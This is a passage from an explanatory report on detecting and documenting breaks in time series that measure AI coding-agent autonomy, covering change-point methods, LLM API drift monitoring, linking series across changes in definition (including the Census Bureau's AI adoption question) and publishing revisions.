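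The experts didn't always agree either. All five marked only 618 of the 5,815 distinct changes that at least one of them marked. A maintainer who judges breaks by eye should therefore ask a second person to mark the chart independently.

*Exploring Statistical Change Point Detection Techniques for Performance Anomaly Detection at Mozilla* (Besbes, Mierzwinski and colleagues, 2026) compares several methods with Mozilla's own rule on 174 series that its engineers had marked. Mozilla compares measurements before and after a code change and sends an alert if *t* exceeds 7 and the change is larger than 2%. In the table, precision is the proportion of reported changes that an engineer had marked, and recall is the proportion of marked changes that the method found. The individual methods use default settings.

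| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Mozilla's rule | 99.2% | 57.7% |
| PELT | 75.0% | 62.6% |
| Bayesian online detection | 57.7% | 80.3% |
| CUSUM | 16.5% | 52.0% |
| At least three of four selected offline methods agree | 86.4% | 75.3% |
| Report no changes at all | 100% | 26.8% |

The last row shows that these scores are inflated. To avoid dividing by zero, Besbes and colleagues count the start of every series as a change that every method finds, so a method that reports nothing still gets 26.8% recall. The scores are more useful for comparing methods than as absolute measures, and the comparison supports requiring several methods to agree. CUSUM did poorly partly because of its default settings, but tuning raised its precision only to 37%.

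Mozilla's rule also does worse in daily use than its 99.2% precision suggests. Of 3,912 groups of alerts in a year, engineers rejected 12.5% as false and hadn't settled another 31.2%, so 18% of the settled groups were false. In 6.8% of all groups, an engineer had added an alert that the system had missed. A threshold of 7 would be too strict for many autonomy series. In the 16-week example, it would miss any step smaller than about 5.3 points.

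Autonomy series are probably harder to search for breaks than performance measurements. Costa and colleagues found that performance measurements vary less and have less autocorrelation than series from fields such as finance or internet traffic. They also left out series with fewer than 50 values and cited earlier work in which the methods did poorly on series with fewer than 30.

Other researchers monitor the models directly. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent the same one-letter prompt to 189 model services every hour and recorded the probabilities of the reply's first token (roughly, its first word). Over more than four months, they flagged 37 suspected changes. In a test with deliberately altered models, the method scored 0.915 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The paper reports responses from four providers, none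 of which confirmed or denied a change, so it is unknown how many of the 37 were false alarms.

The 2026 method from Chauvin and colleagues needs only the reply. It uses prompts for which a model is almost evenly split between two or more first words, because a tiny change to the model can alter how often it picks each word. If the split is even between two words, three replies will all start with the same word 25% of the time, so a single check of one prompt would often give a false alarm. The researchers therefore used five prompts and looked for shifts that lasted at least four days. They flagged 8 of 53 services in 23 days. A public changelog directly confirmed one of the changes, the provider's replacement of one Mistral model with another.

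These monitors can reveal an unannounced change behind the same model name, and a maintainer should add any such change to the change record. But they can't distinguish a new model from a change in the hardware or software that runs it. They also detect changes as small as a single training step, which may have no effect on how independently an agent works.

### Difficulties with autonomy data

Many agent products are too new to have 30 weekly values. Daily values give seven times as many points but much less than seven times the information, because a holiday or an outage affects several days in a row. Daily data also need an adjustment for the day of the week, or the search may find a false break every Saturday. The end-of-year holidays can show up as two breaks, one when people leave and one when they return. Marking the holidays before the search makes these breaks easier to recognise.

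Rapid growth in sessions makes a weekly share less noisy. A share of 40% has a sampling error of 2.4 points with 400 independent sessions a week, but only 0.24 points with 40,000. A method that assumes constant noise may therefore find false breaks in the early weeks. Costa and colleagues found that many methods reported changes very early in a series, often with low accuracy. The analyst can give less weight to weeks with few sessions, and can also search data from a fixed group of users so that an influx of new users doesn't look like a change in behaviour.

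High percentiles are too noisy for most of these methods. It's easier to count the turns that exceed a fixed length, such as last quarter's 99.9th percentile. With 100,000 turns a week, about 100 would exceed it, and chance would move that count by about 10. A rise to 150 would stand out from that variation, but the real variation is larger because a few heavy users produce many of the longest turns.

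Gradual rollouts turn a step in the trend into a slope. A method that looks for steps may find none, or several small ones at arbitrary dates. If the log records when each user updated, the analyst can align users by days since their own update, which turns the slope back into a step at day zero.

Two changes can also cancel each other out, as background subagents and the switch to auto mode may have done for Claude Code's turn duration in mid-August. The overall average then has no break for any method to find.

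### Searching parts of the series

Testing parts of the data separately can reveal unrecorded breaks. It can also narrow down the cause, because a logging fault and a new default setting leave different patterns.

| Series to test | Likely cause if it breaks and the others don't |
|---|---|
| Number of events of each type per turn | Change in logging |
| Share of records with a missing field | Logging fault or renamed field |
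| Headline measure for each client version | Change in that release of the software |
| Headline measure for each plan | New default, price or usage limit |
| Headline measure for each model | New version or setting behind the same name |

The event counts and missing-field rates are the best place to start because they are usually steady, so a fault stands out within days. If the permission-mode field is missing from 0.2% of records one week and 6% the next, something has clearly happened to the log, even without a statistical test. The maintainer can then check whether the auto-approve share changed at the same time.

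Searching more series raises the chance of a false alarm. Testing 20 independent series at the 5% level gives a 64% chance of at least one. Using the 1% limit in Andrews's table, which is equivalent to a *t* of 3.49, reduces this to 18% but makes small steps harder to find. It makes sense to use the stricter limit when searching many series, then check any breaks found against fresh data.

### Why a date doesn't identify the cause

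People who check the changelog after finding a break will almost always find a release near that date. If a product ships three evenly spaced releases a week, no moment is more than about 28 hours from a release. A nearby release would therefore appear in the changelog even if the break was caused by a holiday or a fault in the maintainer's own script.

The date may also be wrong. In the 16-week example, the best-fitting date would be the correct week only about 40% of the time, even if the 2-point step was real. Including one week on either side would leave nine releases to consider. Costa and Besbes and their colleagues counted a detection as correct if it was within five data points of the marked change, which would be five weeks in either direction in a weekly series. Their error rates are therefore weak evidence of how precisely the methods can identify a release.

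A shorter list of candidates makes a match more informative. Before searching, someone can go through the changelog and mark the releases that could plausibly affect the measure. With 10 such releases in a year, a random date has a little under a 20% chance of falling within three days of one, so a match is still weak evidence.

Better evidence comes from testing the effects a suspected release should have had. If it caused the break, the step should appear later for users who updated late and not at all for users who never received the release. The sub-series should also fit the explanation. For example, a new default for Pro users shouldn't change the number of logged events per tool call on Enterprise. The analyst should write down these predictions before checking them, because it's easy to explain almost any pattern afterwards.

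When Mozilla's system finds a slowdown between two tested versions, it tests the versions in between several times until it can identify the responsible change. The maintainer of an autonomy series can similarly check the analysis script by running each old version on the same stored events. But past user behavior can't be rerun, so a change in how closely people supervise the agent is much harder to trace to one release. If several explanations remain, the change record should list the break as unexplained, with a range of possible dates and the candidate causes.

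## Join the segments and publish the series

After dating a break and estimating its size, a maintainer has to decide how to publish the two segments. One option is to convert the older values to the new scale with a link, a rule such as "add 4 points". The maintainer can also publish both segments on their own scales with a visible gap between them, or end the old series and start a new one under a different name.

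Linking the segments suits a measurement break if the maintainer has good evidence of the break's size. Leaving a gap is safer if there was no overlap period, or if the new definition covers something different. Ending the series is best when the measure can no longer be used to answer its original question, as with the approval rate for permission prompts once auto mode has removed most of the prompts.

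A behaviour shift should normally stay visible in the published series. In the invented series where a new default raised the auto-approve share from 34% to 62%, adding the 27.5-point step to the earlier values would change week 1 from 30%, the correct share of sessions that ran without manual approval, to 57.5%.

The maintainer can also publish a second line that subtracts 27.5 points from week 10 onward to estimate how the share would have moved without the new default. That line reaches 37.5% in week 16, while the main line reaches 65%. Its label should state that it estimates the share without the new default and assumes the default's effect stays the same size. That assumption becomes less reliable every month, so the adjusted line should stop after a few months.

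If a release causes both kinds of break, only the measurement part needs a link. Suppose a repaired logger adds 4 points and a new default adds 20. The maintainer would raise the earlier values by 4 points and leave the 20-point increase in the main series.

### Additive, ratio and log-odds links

In the earlier classifier example, the old classifier reported 40% and the new one 44% for the same sessions. At least three simple links fit that result:

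- An additive link adds 4 points to every old value.
- A ratio link multiplies every old value by 44/40, or 1.1.
- A log-odds link multiplies the odds, which are the share divided by the remainder. The odds are 0.667 at 40% and 0.786 at 44%, so the factor is 1.179.

If the old classifier measured a share of 17.5% for an earlier month, the odds are 0.212. Multiplying them by 1.179 gives 0.25, or a share of 20%. The table compares the results of the three links with the value the new classifier would have produced, which we can calculate because the example specifies both classifiers' error rates.

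| Old value (invented) | Additive | Ratio | Log-odds | Known error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17.5% | 21.5% | 19.3% | 20.0% | 18.5% |
| 40% | 44.0% | 44.0% | 44.0% | 44.0% |
| 70% | 74.0% | 77.0% | 73.3% | 78.0% |

All three links are exact at 40%, where the two classifiers overlapped, and wrong at the other levels. The new classifier catches 95% of autonomous sessions and the old one caught 85%, so the gap between them is a tenth of the true share. That gap is 1 point in the first row, where the true share is 10%, and 8 points in the last row, where it is 80%.

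The ratio link isn't always the closest. It is here because the gap between the classifiers grows with the share of autonomous sessions. If the new classifier had reduced false positives instead, the gap would be largest when few sessions are autonomous. With a specificity of 0.95 instead of 0.90 and no other change, the new classifier would report 13% for the month that the old one reported as 17.5%. The additive link would come closest, at 14.5%, and the ratio link would give 16.2%.

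A log-odds link at least keeps every result between 0% and 100%, whereas a ratio of 1.1 turns 95% into 104.5%.

It's better to measure the difference at two levels. As long as the error rates stay constant, a straight line converts old values to new ones exactly. In this example, the line is

new value = 1.133 × old value − 1.33 points

Overlaps at 17.5% and 40% would be enough to find the line, but overlaps do need to be far apart. If the maintainer measured the difference at 38% and 42%, with a margin of error of 1 point each time, extending the line down to 17.5% would give a margin of about 8 points.

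### How link errors add up

A product that changes its classifier every quarter needs ten links in two and a half years. If each link has an independent margin of error of 1 point, the margin for the oldest values is 1 × √10, or about 3.2 points. An apparent rise of 3 points over the whole period could therefore come entirely from error in the links, even without any sampling error.

Independent errors in the links partly cancel out, but a bias they share adds up. Suppose the company can re-label sessions only from users who agreed to it, and this makes every link half a point too high. Ten links would then make the oldest values 5 points too high.

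The margin applies to each comparison, not to the whole series. Comparing two values across a single break involves one link, whatever happened in other years. If the link is additive, it doesn't affect the difference between two values in the same segment, because it moves both by the same amount.

The company can avoid the chain by running the newest classifier directly on stored sessions from the oldest segment. The values for that segment then depend on one comparison instead of ten. This works only if the company kept the sessions and is still allowed to analyse them.

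### The US Census Bureau's AI question

A change in a US Census Bureau survey shows how hard it is to join two segments without an overlap. The bureau surveys about 200,000 businesses every two weeks. From September 2023, it asked whether a business had used AI in the last two weeks "in producing goods or services". In November 2025, it broadened the question to AI use "in any of its business functions", which also covers work such as marketing and accounting.

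The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) puts adoption at about 10% on the old wording and 17% on the new one. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, averages four survey rounds and gets about 18% for the end of 2025. Growth can explain very little of the jump. Allen reports that adoption rose by 3.9 percentage points in the year to September. At that pace, it would have risen by less than half a point in the six weeks between the last answers to the old wording and the first answers to the new one.

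Those six weeks are missing because of a government shutdown. The Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology* (2026) states that the Bureau collected no data from October 6 to November 16, 2025, and leaves gaps for those weeks in its charts and download files. The methodology gives no factor for converting answers under the old wording to the new one. The Bureau's article *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) explains how the wording changed and reports AI adoption of 17% to 20% between December 2025 and May 2026.

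The Census Bureau apparently ran no overlap, meaning it didn't give the old and new wording to comparable groups of businesses. Its *Non-Substantive Change Request* (2025), which covers extra AI questions introduced at the same time as the new wording, mentions two rounds of cognitive testing, which checks how people understand questions, but no such comparison. Its questionnaire, the *Business Trends and Outlook Survey* (2025), includes only the new wording.

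The Bureau could still use its records to compare the same firms' answers to the old and new questions. It contacts each business every 12 weeks, so half of the sample was due to answer the new question between November 17 and December 28, 12 weeks after it was due to answer the old one. This comparison would remove differences between samples, but it would still include 12 weeks of growth, or about 0.9 points at the earlier pace. Responding is voluntary and only about a tenth of businesses answered the extra questions, so few may have answered both times.

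Those extra questions offer another partial bridge. They list 15 business functions, including producing goods and providing services. Counting the firms that said yes to either of those two would come close to the old definition. But the questions cover the last six months instead of two weeks, and the examples may remind people of uses they would otherwise have missed.

One national link wouldn't work because the jump differed by industry in Allen's figures. It was 10.6 points in professional services, an increase of 47%, and 7.5 points in manufacturing, an increase of 159%. These figures imply that manufacturing rose from about 4.7% to 12.2%, but applying the professional services change to it would give about 15.3% with an additive link, 6.9% with a ratio and just under 8% with log-odds. The pattern by firm size also changed. The smallest and largest firms had the highest adoption rates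 under the old wording, but the smallest firms are clearly behind the larger ones under the new wording.

A link borrowed from another survey was even less accurate. In Europe, about five times as many firms use AI for any purpose as use it in production. The St. Louis Fed applied the European relationship to the US figure of 7% for early 2025 and got 34%. Applied to the October figure of 10%, it gives 45.4%, far above the 17% that the Bureau then measured. The surveys also differ in that the European one lists eight specific AI technologies, so it may pick up more uses.

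Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* reports that a Census economist opposed the change because it meant losing the ability to track growth from 2023 to 2025. Ramp supports the change but overstates its effect in saying that it makes the earlier data essentially worthless. The old answers still show how adoption in production grew over those two years, though they can't show how much it grew across the change.

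Broadening "auto-approved" to include acceptEdits sessions would create a similar problem in an autonomy series. The number of sessions added depends on how people use that mode, which may have changed over time. We therefore can't reliably use a conversion factor from one month to estimate what the figure would have been under the wider definition a year earlier.

### What to include in a release

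The OECD's *Data and Metadata Reporting and Presentation Handbook* (2007) advises statistical agencies to mark a break in both the table and the chart, and not to draw a line between the points on either side. It also advises them to explain when and why the break happened, how the definitions differ and, where possible, how large the effect is.

The OECD recommends revising past values as far back as the data and resources allow, ideally by two to three years. It also warns that a conversion factor strictly applies only to the period when both versions ran. For a coding agent, two or three years may be longer than the product has existed, and the measure may have changed a lot in that time. Converting values far from any level observed during an overlap would be misleading, so the maintainer should leave them as a separate segment.

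A table of the series should include both the original and linked values. In this invented example, a company switched classifiers in August and re-labelled stored sessions from January and July, with a margin of 1 point for each month.

| Month (invented) | Classifier | Original value | Value on the new scale | Margin from the link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | Old | 17.5% | 18.5% | 1.0 point |
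| April | Old | 25.0% | 27.0% | 0.7 points |
| July | Old | 40.0% | 44.0% | 1.0 point |
| October | New | 46.0% | 46.0% | None |

The original values rise by 6 points between July and October, but the linked values rise by only 2. April's value has a smaller margin of error because it uses both measurements. Readers who disagree with the link can apply their own to the original values.

The change record should explain where the link came from. An entry for this switch could look like this:

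| Field | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Change | New classifier for the autonomous share |
| Dates | August 1, with no gradual rollout |
| Sessions affected | All interactive sessions |
| Kind of break | Measurement break |
| Estimated size | 1 point at 17.5% and 4 points at 40% |
| Evidence | Both classifiers run on stored sessions from January and July |
| Entry history | Added July 20, size added September 3 |

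The last field lets readers see whether an earlier release took the change into account.

Each definition needs a version number and its full text, including what the measure counts and how the analyst weights it. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, reports that 18% of firms used AI, or 32% when larger employers get more weight. An auto-approve share could likewise depend on whether each session or each user gets equal weight.

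It is easy to leave an old definition in a chart note. A poster of the Census results by Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) mentions the revised wording and reports adoption of about 18%, but the note under its charts still defines current use as using AI "in producing goods or services". A version number next to each figure would make such mistakes easier to catch.

The release also needs a revision policy covering what triggers changes to past values, how far back the changes go and where readers can find the old values. The OECD's *A framework for recording and communicating revisions* (2019) proposes a common vocabulary for explaining such changes. The IMF argues in its guidance on quarterly economic data that withholding known revisions damages trust more than revising often, though companies may worry that frequent revisions look careless. If the company finds a mistake, it should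 correct the figures promptly and explain what went wrong.

The company should choose its linking method before it sees the linked series. Otherwise it might pick the method that gives the most convenient trend. A company that wants to show growing trust might leave an upward step in the series, while one facing questions about unsupervised agents might remove it.

The company should keep the definitions of a few measures fixed for at least a year, even if its main measure changes. A reasonable set would be the share of sessions that start in each permission mode, human interventions per 100 turns, and the time from a human message until the main agent and all its subagents stop. The company can add better measures alongside them. If it has to change one of the fixed measures, it should first run the old and new versions together.

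### Checks for readers without access to the data

An outside reader usually can't estimate a link, but can often find out whether a claimed trend depends on one.

- Check which definition, classifier and group of products each figure uses. If they differ and the company gives no link, the size of the change is unknown.
- Calculate the change within each segment. In the Census data, comparing 10% in October with 20% the following spring suggests that adoption doubled, but the figures on the new wording only ranged from 17% to 20%. Poleg, in *Business AI adoption accelerated before the survey changed*, does this for the old wording and finds that growth sped up from 1.2 to 4.4 points a year around August 2024. Poleg chose that date by searching the data, and describes it as exploratory.
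- Look for another series that the change didn't affect. Allen reports that a separate survey of individuals found generative AI use at work rising by 9.7 points, to about 41%, in the year to November 2025. It grew fastest in the last quarter, so a little of the Census jump may be real, but nothing in that survey suggests that adoption nearly doubled in six weeks.
- Compare the claimed change with the link's margin of error. If a company reports a 2-point rise across three links with independent margins of 1 point each, the links alone have a margin of 1.7 points, and sampling error comes on top.
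- Save a copy of each release and compare the values for the same months. If they differ without an entry in the change record, ask the company why.

These checks can show that a claim is weak, but they can't rule out a logging change that the company never disclosed.

### Costs to the company

A public change record can reveal plans that a company wants to keep secret. The OECD advises agencies to warn users well before a break, and many agencies publish a discussion paper months ahead. A software vendor may not want competitors to know about a new default that early, and announcing it can change what users do. The vendor can keep a complete internal record and publish each product change on the day of its release. It has less reason to keep a new classifier or session rule secret, so it can announce those in advance.

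Describing a security flaw before everyone has the fix could help attackers, and describing a small test could reveal an unreleased feature. In these cases, the company could publish a short entry with the dates, the share of sessions affected and the measures at risk, then add the details later. Readers would at least know not to interpret a jump in those weeks as a trend.

Publishing two versions of a series can also expose private information. Eurostat's *Backcasting* points to this risk when statistical offices publish data under both an old and a new industry classification. Suppose the old version covers 1,000 sessions, 400 of them auto-approved, and the new version adds one customer, bringing the totals to 1,100 sessions and 490 auto-approved. Anyone can subtract the old totals from the new ones and learn that this customer auto-approved 90 of its 100 sessions.

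A minimum group size for each table doesn't prevent this, because both totals are large. The company also has to check the differences between versions, and combine or withhold groups where a difference covers too few customers. *Adoption Telemetry* (Young, 2026) proposes measuring workplace AI use only for groups above a minimum size, partly because scoring individuals would turn the measurement into surveillance. The same rule would suit a company that tracks its own developers' use of an agent.

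Maintaining old instruments takes staff time and computing. According to the OECD handbook, the UK's Office for National Statistics spent about three months of staff time building a system to archive each monthly release of a new index and analyse its revisions. For an autonomy series, running an old classifier on 1,900 sessions every quarter would mean classifying 7,600 sessions a year, which a large vendor could probably afford. Small companies may be able to run the comparison only when they change something.

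A company could retire an old classifier after a planned overlap with the new one, as long as it keeps the original values, the old classifier's instructions and the results of the comparison. Similarly, Eurostat's methods for converting past data require business registers to carry both the old and new industry codes for at least one reference year. In its rules, the European Commission asks countries to convert their 2021–2023 data on global value chains to the new classification, but the original figures remain authoritative.
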